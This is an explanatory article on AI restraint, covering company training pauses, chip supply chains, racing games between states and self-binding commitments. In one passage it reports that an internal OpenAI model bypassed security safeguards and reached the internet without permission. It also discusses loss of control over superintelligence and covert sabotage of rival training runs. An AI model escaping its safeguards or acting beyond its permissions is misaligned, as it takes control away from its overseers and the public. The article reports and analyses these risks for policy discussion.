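# Restraint in frontier AI: how developers and states limit their own capability and rely on interdependence

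## What it means to forgo unilateral capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and governments now treat the chips they depend on as strategic goods. In 2026 some of these companies voluntarily delayed or withheld models, and researchers began to work out how a state might commit to similar restraint.

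Unilateral capability is capability that an actor can build and use without anyone else's consent or supplies. Restraint is choosing not to build a capability within one's reach, not to use it, or not to be able to use it alone. An actor that chooses restraint usually comes to depend to some degree on others' promises, their equipment, or their need for what it sells. Interdependence is dependence that runs both ways, so that each side would lose something hard to replace if the relationship ended.

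### Three kinds of restraint

The simplest way to forgo a capability is not to build it. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any security incident had prompted it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had delayed training in September because one of its internal models had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both delays are examples of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

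An actor can also build a capability and then withhold it or decline to use it. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors.

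The remaining way to forgo unilateral capability is to hold a capability only in a form that needs others' consent. The clearest AI example is still a proposal, from Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). The United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke a promise not to threaten other states' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today.

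The three differ in how easily the actor can reverse them. Anthropic can start training in January, and it can release a finished model any day. A state whose chips are in another country has to take the host into account. Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, for a state that has overwhelming AI power and decides not to use it to threaten its rivals' survival; they treat never acquiring that power as a separate policy. The wider sense is more useful for comparing companies with states, because most of what companies have done so far is delay.

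### The supply chain behind a frontier model

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Several steps in making the chips are chokepoints, controlled by one or a few suppliers that are slow to replace. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and TSMC joins the memory and processor in one package. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the finished accelerators. Nvidia's account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research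 institute Epoch AI. The accelerators go into data centres, of which the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Customs records and production data suggest that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

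*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, because many large systems serve remote users through cloud services. The American share also does not belong to the American state. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI count from May 2025 put China's share at 15%, but it measured the performance of GPU clusters, so comparing it with the later figure for China does not show that China has lost ground.

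No country controls the whole AI chip supply chain. American companies need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. China has gone furthest towards a separate chain, because export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Unilateral capability is therefore a matter of degree. The United States comes closest, mainly because most AI chips are already there, but it depends on foreign suppliers for the next generation.

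### Choice, inability and the actors in between

A state that could not train a frontier model gives up nothing by not training one, and its neighbours learn nothing about its intentions from this. For many middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry to match the American or Chinese one, whether they could train such a model depends on how far ahead one looks.

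In 2026 even a rich country mostly cannot buy its way to the AI frontier, because it would have to wait for chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity and notes that new factories take years to build. Four American chip designers took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the shortage is likely to last through 2027.

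European AI data centres will probably grow from around 2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes that most of the announced projects go ahead. The world total was already some tens of gigawatts in late 2025. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that middle powers lack the computing power for rival frontier models but could pool their budgets, research institutions and expertise in a shared programme. Governments that could do this and decline are forgoing capability they might have by 2031, but hardly any they could have in 2026. The two cases are easy to confuse because governments have an incentive to present capability they cannot build as capability they chose to forgo.

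Some middle powers that have no frontier model of their own can still exercise restraint by not using their leverage over key hardware. The Netherlands could in principle use its hold on lithography machines to extract concessions, and South Korea could do the same with memory. A leading state, most obviously the United States, could forgo more: building the next generation of models, using its lead against rivals, or keeping sole control of its chips.

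A developer can give up training runs, releases, some uses of its models, and the income they bring. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways to do this alone. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down to work on safety, but only for as long as it stays ahead. Or it can drop out of the race and fall behind, while the remaining competitors continue to pose the risk it wanted to avoid. He sees some value in dropping out, since the developer can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

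Developers' actions also affect how other countries judge the state they work in. The US Defense Department has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and foreign governments may assume these companies are closer to the US government than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the successes of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as a sign of American state power. A pause at one company may therefore reassure a foreign government less than the company hopes, if that government thinks the company's own government could get the same capability from a competitor.

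### Why a promise to hold back is hard to believe

Suppose that two states, A and B, can each race towards AI that far surpasses humans or hold back. In a simple set of risks from Carlsmith, each state thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither races. To turn these risks into payoffs, let a world order led by one's own side be worth 100, a shared order 50, and extinction 0. Let an order led by the rival also be worth 0, a harsh assumption that affects the result. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

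Joint restraint is then worth 90% of 50, or 45, to each side. If only one side races, its payoff is 50% of 100, or 50, and the other side's is 0. If both race, each has a 50% chance of that 50, which is worth 25. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 45, 45 | 0, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 45 if both hold back and 25 if both race, so both prefer joint restraint. But if B holds back, A gets 50 by racing and 45 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 25 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 25 each.

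A promise from A to hold back would not solve the problem, because B would see that A gains 5 points by breaking it once B has relied on it. A lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believwill be kept when keeping it becomes burdensome. Patell and Guest explain that in game theory, the reason must be that keeping the promise will be rational when the time comes. Real governments sometimes trust each other on weaker grounds. A state can strengthen its promise with a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that shows the state's intentions or changes its incentives, or with a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a later hostile act very difficult or impossible.

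Changing the payoffs can have some of the same effect. If racing carries a penalty of 10 points, such as sanctions or lost chip supplies, racing alone brings 40, less than the 45 from joint restraint, so neither side wants to race first. If B is already racing, however, A still does better by racing too, with 15 rather than 0. Only a penalty above 25 would make restraint the better choice whatever B does.

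A smaller prize has a similar effect. If sole victory is worth 80 instead of 100, racing alone is worth 40, and joint restraint again holds once both sides have adopted it. Some writers expect the prize to be enormous. They think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power to get one's way against all rivals and to keep that position. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could provide this, since the winner would also have to be nearly safe from retaliation.

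Now suppose B may notice A's race early enough to join it on equal terms, which would leave A with 25 instead of 50. If the chance of this is *q*, racing is worth 50 − 25*q* to A, which falls below 45 once *q* is greater than one in five. So the monitoring doesn't have to be very good, as long as it works early and B can respond. It may still be hard to provide, because rivals would have to check the AI systems they know about and also rule out systems they don't know about. According to Patell and Guest, ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the country concerned.

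Carlsmith gave the risk figures to argue against assuming a prisoner's dilemma. A world led by the rival might be bad but still better than extinction, worth 20 rather than 0. If the shared order is then worth 60, halfway between the two victories, joint restraint is worth 54 and racing alone is still worth 50. Neither side then has a reason to defect from joint restraint, even without a penalty, though each would still race if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable once both players expect it. A government that assumes the other side will defect can therefore help cause that defection.

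None of this helps with a government that does not believe in the extinction risk. With the original values and no risk, it would expect 50 from joint restraint, 50 from a joint race and 100 from racing alone, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith grants that such beliefs can make the real situation worse than either game, and he does not claim that the incentives currently favour slowing down.

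### Where the positions divide

There are four positions on this problem. Some hold that a state or company should keep its own capability, because the side that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. Others want the leading power to bind itself, chiefly to lower the risk of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be too strong later. A third group favors embedding, which means gaining security or influence by making one's economy something others rely on. A fourth wants joint restraint, with shared infrastructure and inspection so that nobody has to hold back alone.

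Two of the disagreements are about history: how states fared after giving up or limiting weapons, and whether economic integration with other countries made states such as Japan and West Germany safer. Two more are about whether reliance on foreign chips and models protects a country or leaves it vulnerable to being cut off, and how much a pause reduces a lead. The last two are about whether developers keep their promises when competitors press ahead, and whether suppliers or governments can keep AI in a limited military role once an army wants to use it for more.

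## The case for keeping one's own capability

In the game above, a state that holds back while its rival races ends up with nothing. Opponents of restraint think leading states face that risk in practice. Some people make a related argument for middle powers, which could lose access to other countries' models at short notice.

### Staying ahead

No authority can make states keep their promises, so a government that gives up a capability has to hope that its rival's restraint will outlast changes of leader and circumstance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government that puts its own survival first might do it. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance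 that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds, because that carries the lower risk of disaster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought it might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead for safety, so that it could use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. He was open to a deal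 with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

A lead of a few months does not always compound. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that discovering a new material a few months early hardly matters if it takes 24 months to manufacture anything. He expects the advantage to grow if AI also speeds up manufacturing and testing, because each better product would then supply data for the next one sooner. The economic half of Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on faster manufacturing as well as faster software research. The military half may not, since a state could use a lead in cyberattack without manufacturing anything.

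The US government's official case is broader and does not depend on superintelligence. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a government web page, describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards and gains economic and security benefits. Trump went further in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He also claimed that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In December he wrote that the winner of the superintelligence race wins, and called chips the most important weapon in the world, according to O Liberal's *Trump defende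 CEO da Nvidia e pede fim de investigação*.

The Trump administration objects to binding rules on AI, above all international ones, but not to a company slowing down on its own. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should be responsible and stop pretending they need permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in November that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation".

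Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks American companies can slow down only within their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He also thinks a broad agreement on the speed of development would be hard to reach, since the incentive to break it could be enormous. He and Trump both want a lead, and they disagree mostly about whether to use some of it for safety.

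### How dependence becomes leverage

A middle power has no lead in AI to protect, but whoever supplies its models can have power over it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how this kind of power works, using international payment networks and the internet as examples.

In their theory, a newcomer to a network gains most by connecting to the node that already has the most connections, so a bank joins the payment-messaging system that other banks use. The large nodes also get cheaper and better with experience. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs. Companies usually build these hubs for profit, with no strategic purpose, but the hubs are hard to replace because many users would have to leave together and nobody wants to leave first.

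Hubs also have a physical and legal location. A state with authority over a hub can make the company that runs it hand over information about what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also order the company to shut out an opponent, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs laws and agencies that can compel the company, and some states that host important hubs do not have them. But using either power gives everyone else a reason to build a way around the hub.

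Frontier AI fits the theory quite well. A foreign ministry that uses an American model in an American data centre sends its questions through a company that is under US jurisdiction and can end the service. US export-control laws also reach both models and chips. The theory explains why a country might fear this dependence, but it does not show that the country needs its own frontier model. A second supplier, or a hub that the US needs in return, would also reduce the danger.

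### The $500 billion project

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and cut off its allies as a side effect. In response, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that it would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht thinks building one is the only complete protection if frontier models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and allies cannot rely on the United States for access.

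| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power for the first phase | 25 |
| Buying up parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Grid improvements and power generation | 10 |
| Energy running costs | 3 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

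The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht claims only that the order of magnitude is right, and some of the details are imprecise. He budgets about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years they would cost between $3 billion and $5 billion. This error makes little difference to the total. The chips affect it far more, and they would need 5–6 gigawatts of power, well over twice the capacity that Europe's AI data centres will probably have at the end of 2026.

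Five American companies will together spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, which concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that spending. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year. He thinks it could still compete, because the American companies need much of their computing power to serve billions of customers, while the project would have almost no customers at first.

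Money is only one of the conditions. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend so much on American security guarantees. Washington would try to lure members away one at a time with data centres or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, each member would have to irrevocably commit most of its money, staff and infrastructure in advance. A single company would do the technical work, with a senior official from each country keeping governments informed and stopping them from interfering.

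The project would also have to buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government would have strong reasons to stop the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold the lithography machines and materials that American chipmaking needs if the US blocked the chips. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the sale. He calls this a highly risky bet, and it would use up leverage that the same countries could use to secure access to American models.

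Even if everything went well, the coalition would not have unilateral capability in the strict sense, because its own model would run on foreign chips. Having that model would still be a gain, since chips already in a European data centre keep working after an export ban, whereas a foreign company can withdraw a model overnight. But the coalition would need new chips every few years to stay at the frontier, and each time an export ban could block the purchase.

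The project would face a similar problem with coding agents, the AI systems that now write much of the software in frontier laboratories. It would need American agents until it could build its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. Leicht guesses that the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch if things go well. It would then need customers, and governments might steer domestic firms towards it.

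Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. Treasuries would have to borrow enormous sums for a speculative venture without a clear business case, and the United States could retaliate over trade, intelligence sharing or Ukraine. He told Reed that each six months of delay adds roughly $100 billion to the price. He would rather middle powers supplied things that the American AI industry needs, and built a model only if that fails. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) also argue that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. Treating the project as a fallback creates a timing problem, because by the time a government is sure that it has lost access, the project will cost more and American chips will be harder to get.

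Existing plans are much smaller than Leicht's. Canada announced a sovereign compute strategy worth C$2 billion in 2024. In 2025 the European Union set aside €20 billion for a handful of "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan. These programmes may be useful for research and for running models, but they could not support a frontier developer for long. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a frontier AI partnership of mid-sized economies. Supporters of a joint project point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

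Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a cheaper option, in which middle powers pool money and talent in an open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. Leicht thinks this fails whether or not America keeps selling its best models. Buying them is cheaper than building one while they are on sale, and if America withholds them, followers can no longer study or imitate them and a second-best model is not good enough.

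That leaves out the cases in between, where a supplier might raise its prices, attach political conditions or cut a country off for three months. An adequate substitute would help with all of these. Leicht grants that fast followers weaken American developers' leverage a little, and he supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing, because it dismisses everything below a level of ambition that governments are very unlikely to reach.

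### The Manhattan Trap

In the main reply to the case for racing, Katzke and Futerman accept its premises. They point out that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage and governments know this. They argue that a race under those conditions would probably end in war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

The argument about war starts from the premise that superintelligence would be decisive only if it could stop other nuclear powers from retaliating. A rival that expected this would regard the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres with cyber or conventional weapons before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be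 racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time for safety.

Aschenbrenner wants America to have a wide lead so that it can be careful, but a wide lead also gives China the strongest reason to attack. That risk changes the opening example. If racing brought a 15% chance of a disastrous war as well as the 10% chance of losing control, the total risk would be about 23.5%, and holding back, with its 20% risk, would be safer.

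The evidence that a rival would attack is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game do not risk their own cities. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before the first Soviet test in 1949, even though only the United States had the bomb. To attack, a Chinese government would have to be confident that superintelligence was close, that an attack would stop it and that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. War is a serious possibility under these assumptions, but it is not the default outcome.

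Loss of control is the better-supported danger, because a system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power would threaten even the state that built it if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would make loss of control more likely. They argue that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly, since rivals would copy slower progress or intervene. That speed would leave little time to test whether older safety methods still work.

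This second step is less certain. A country could pull ahead gradually if export controls kept its rivals short of chips for long enough. That would give it more time to test each system, but the extra time would help only if the country used it for safety. Trump's position is harder to defend, because he promises an enormous prize for the winner and calls the fear that AI could take over "a hoax", according to The Straits Times. A system powerful enough to be worth that prize would also be very dangerous to lose control of.

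The third danger arises even if the state keeps control. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project director or a group of security officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that America had over the world, which would make a coup much easier. Secrecy and haste would also leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race would probably destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

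A defender of racing could accept the risk and still prefer it to a Chinese victory. The risk also depends on how power is divided. Several competing companies are harder to capture than one secret state project, and the multinational company that Leicht describes would answer to several governments. But these arrangements only help if they last until the system is finished, and governments will want tighter control as its military value becomes clear. The argument strongly supports limits on who may command such a system, but it is a weaker reason for a democracy to let an authoritarian state build one first.

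Katzke and Futerman argue that the three dangers put states in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

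The result depends heavily on the values assigned to each outcome. In the stag hunt based on Carlsmith's risks, joint restraint is worth 54, racing alone 50, a joint race 29, and holding back alone 8. With these values, holding back is better only if the rival is at least 84% likely to do the same. A government that sees racing alone as almost as good as a shared order will need very strong assurance that its rival will hold back. Whether imperfect inspection is enough depends mainly on governments' views of how bad it would be to win the race.

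Inspectors would also need to be able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect one to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute. A further difficulty in 2026 is that the leading companies sell the same general-purpose models they use to develop the next ones, so an inspector would find it hard to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary AI business.

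Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to Aschenbrenner, and to Trump when he talks about a race that one side wins outright. It doesn't refute the official American case about markets and standards, since they say explicitly that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to attack a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making such a bid could start by secretly degrading its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors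 think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are so exposed. They want governments to make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and to build data centres far from cities.

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence by sabotage to work. Satellites can find a data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government might miss a real bid for dominance or start a war over a false alarm. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to come beforehand and relies on guesses about what a rival is about to achieve. Sabotage may also only delay the rival,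 which can keep copies of its models and rebuild.

The threat of sabotage probably makes an open dash for superintelligence less attractive, but it gives states little reason to give up their own capability. To make the threat believable, they need good intelligence gathering and strong cyber forces, and both increasingly depend on advanced AI. A middle power without them would have to rely on one great power to stop the other.

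## The case for a leading power that binds itself

In Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, the state that is behind deters a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The state that is ahead could also act, by giving its rival less reason to attack. The rival most fears what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the winner uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten the rival's survival as a country. A government that expects this may risk nuclear war to prevent it.

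The leading state would benefit from avoiding such an attack even if it expected to win the war that followed. It would give up only the option of trampling its rivals, and could still use AI to grow richer and defend itself. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

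A government that never intended to abuse its power over others loses very little by promising not to, but its promise is hard to trust because a government that did intend to would make the same one.

### The power to bind oneself

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls an idea he had as a graduate student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a buyer and a seller would each accept any price within a certain range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. The buyer can gain by making it impossible for himself to pay more than a low price in that range, because the seller then has to accept that price or lose the deal.

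Schelling was mostly interested in threats and bargaining, but the same reasoning applies to reassurance. A state that gives up its ability to attack becomes safer if its rival can see that the ability is gone, because the rival then has less reason to attack first.

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, applied a similar idea to states that win major wars. A winner suddenly has far more power than its neighbours. It can dominate them, abandon them, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so they will accept a lasting order more readily if the winner binds itself. The winner gives up some short-term gains and, in exchange, locks the others into arrangements that suit it.

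These institutions work by making it less important who is ahead at any one time. A state that loses a dispute knows its loss is limited and the winner cannot use it to gain a permanent advantage. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's description of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Britain tried to use institutions after the Napoleonic Wars, but the other powers were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander's foreign policy depended heavily on his personal views. Woodrow Wilson came close to an institutional settlement in 1919, and Ikenberry blames his failure mostly on stubbornness and missed opportunities. After 1945 the United States was stronger than the leading power had been in 1815 or 1919, and it helped found the United Nations,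 NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. Its allies could see how American policy was made and try to influence it.

The end of the Cold War offers the closest parallel to AI, because a rival had to accept a large shift in power. Ikenberry thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its survival did not depend on Western restraint. A state whose rival held a true decisive strategic advantage would have no such protection.

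Even in the cases that support Ikenberry, it is uncertain how much the institutions restrained the strongest state. He acknowledges that the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that binding institutions effectively limit a dominant power. Ikenberry's winners also had a reason to bargain because they wanted lasting cooperation. A state that could get its way against everyone indefinitely would need cooperation much less, and it would have to convince its rival before it gained that power.

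### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest look for promises that could survive such a shift in power. They begin with four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether keeping the promise saves it money. In the appendices, they model the problem as a game between state A, which is about to gain overwhelming power, and state B, which must decide whether to attack first. A may be peaceful or aggressive, and B cannot tell which.

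Suppose, purely for illustration, that each side would lose 20 in a war now. If B does not attack and A later tramples it, B loses 100, while an aggressive A gains 60 and a peaceful A gains nothing. If A holds back, both sides get 0. Without any signal, B will attack if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to trample it, because waiting then has an expected loss of more than 20.

A state ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would be penalized for breaking. For example, a leader who broke a public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose face at home and abroad. The promise works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Suppose state A, if aggressive, would gain 60 by violating state B's sovereignty. If the penalty is 40, an aggressive A still comes out 20 ahead, so B has no reason to believe the pledge. If the penalty is 70, A would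 end up 10 worse off, so even an aggressive A will hold back.

A pledge with such a penalty makes B safer but reveals little about A's intentions, because an aggressive A would also make the pledge to avoid being attacked. Patell and Guest find one exception, which is that an aggressive A might rather fight now than leave its future advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up and become dangerous. If that were so and the penalty were above 80 in this example, an aggressive A would refuse to make the pledge, and B would learn something from the refusal.

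Sunk costs are costs that a state pays immediately, whatever it does later. The usual example is mobilising troops in a crisis, which shows that a government cares enough about the dispute to spend money on it. Sunk costs can help a state show that it is willing to fight, but they work badly for showing that it will not. A peaceful A would pay up to 20 to be believed, because it would avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to gain 60, so it will match whatever a peaceful A spends. Once A has spent the money, trampling B is also just as attractive as before.

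Installment costs have the same weakness. A state will have to pay these in future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a military base in a country it has promised to defend. An aggressive A would accept years of upkeep for the chance to dominate afterwards.

Reducible costs are costs that a state pays at the start and can partly recover later. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the cost if there is a war, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable. To make a promise of restraint believable, the state has to be able to recover the cost by staying peaceful. It could, for example, hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Unlike a pledge, this does not depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish the state for breaking its word.

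The table shows what an aggressive A would get under each kind of signal if the cost were 70 and B did not attack.

| Signal | Example | A breaks the promise | A keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public pledge | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | Mobilising troops | −10 | −70 |
| Installment cost | Upkeep of a foreign base | −10 | −70 |
| Reducible cost | Deposit with a third party | −10 | 0 |

Breaking the promise always leaves A with −10. With a sunk or installment cost, keeping it leaves A even worse off, because A loses the 70 either way and gains nothing by holding back. An aggressive state prefers restraint only if the pledge carries a large penalty or a large enough deposit.

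### When power and leaders change

The penalty has to be large enough when the state could break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose the penalty of 70 consists of lost trade and damaged relations. If AI later makes A so rich and powerful that it values these at only 30, A will gain a net 30 by trampling B. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack now, however large the penalty is today.

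Reputation is especially likely to lose its force. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if their own country seems to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may not need anything from them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still have some effect, because a leader might rather outgrow rivals peacefully and be admired than rule over them as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough on its own.

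The type-shift problem arises because a state's leaders and their aims can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose an election, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No leader has ever had this much power, so a leader's record is weak evidence of how he or she would use it.

In the appendix on type shifts, the highest chance B will tolerate of a peaceful A turning aggressive is B's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. With the illustrative numbers, this is 20 divided by 100, or 20%. If B could wreck A's AI programme with a cyberattack at a loss to itself of only 2, it would tolerate no more than 2%. Sabotage that does the attacker little harm, which Hendrycks and colleagues rely on for deterrence, would therefore make it harder for a state to reassure its rival. But the model assumes that the attack succeeds, and a government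 that thought A might recover and retaliate would be more willing to wait.

This limit matters only if an aggressive successor would gain more from breaking the promise than they would lose from the penalty. A lasting promise therefore needs a penalty large enough to deter the most ambitious leader who might plausibly come to power, at a time when the gain from breaking it may be far larger than it is now. Nobody can calculate in advance how large that penalty must be.

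### Rules for models, secret programmes and war

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could start on without major technical breakthroughs. They expect each to be too weak on its own, but think several together might reassure a rival.

One way to bind a leading power is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. If developers trained models to follow the same principle, the models would refuse to help violate it. But training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers want, and users often find ways around refusals. The government could also have the clause removed.

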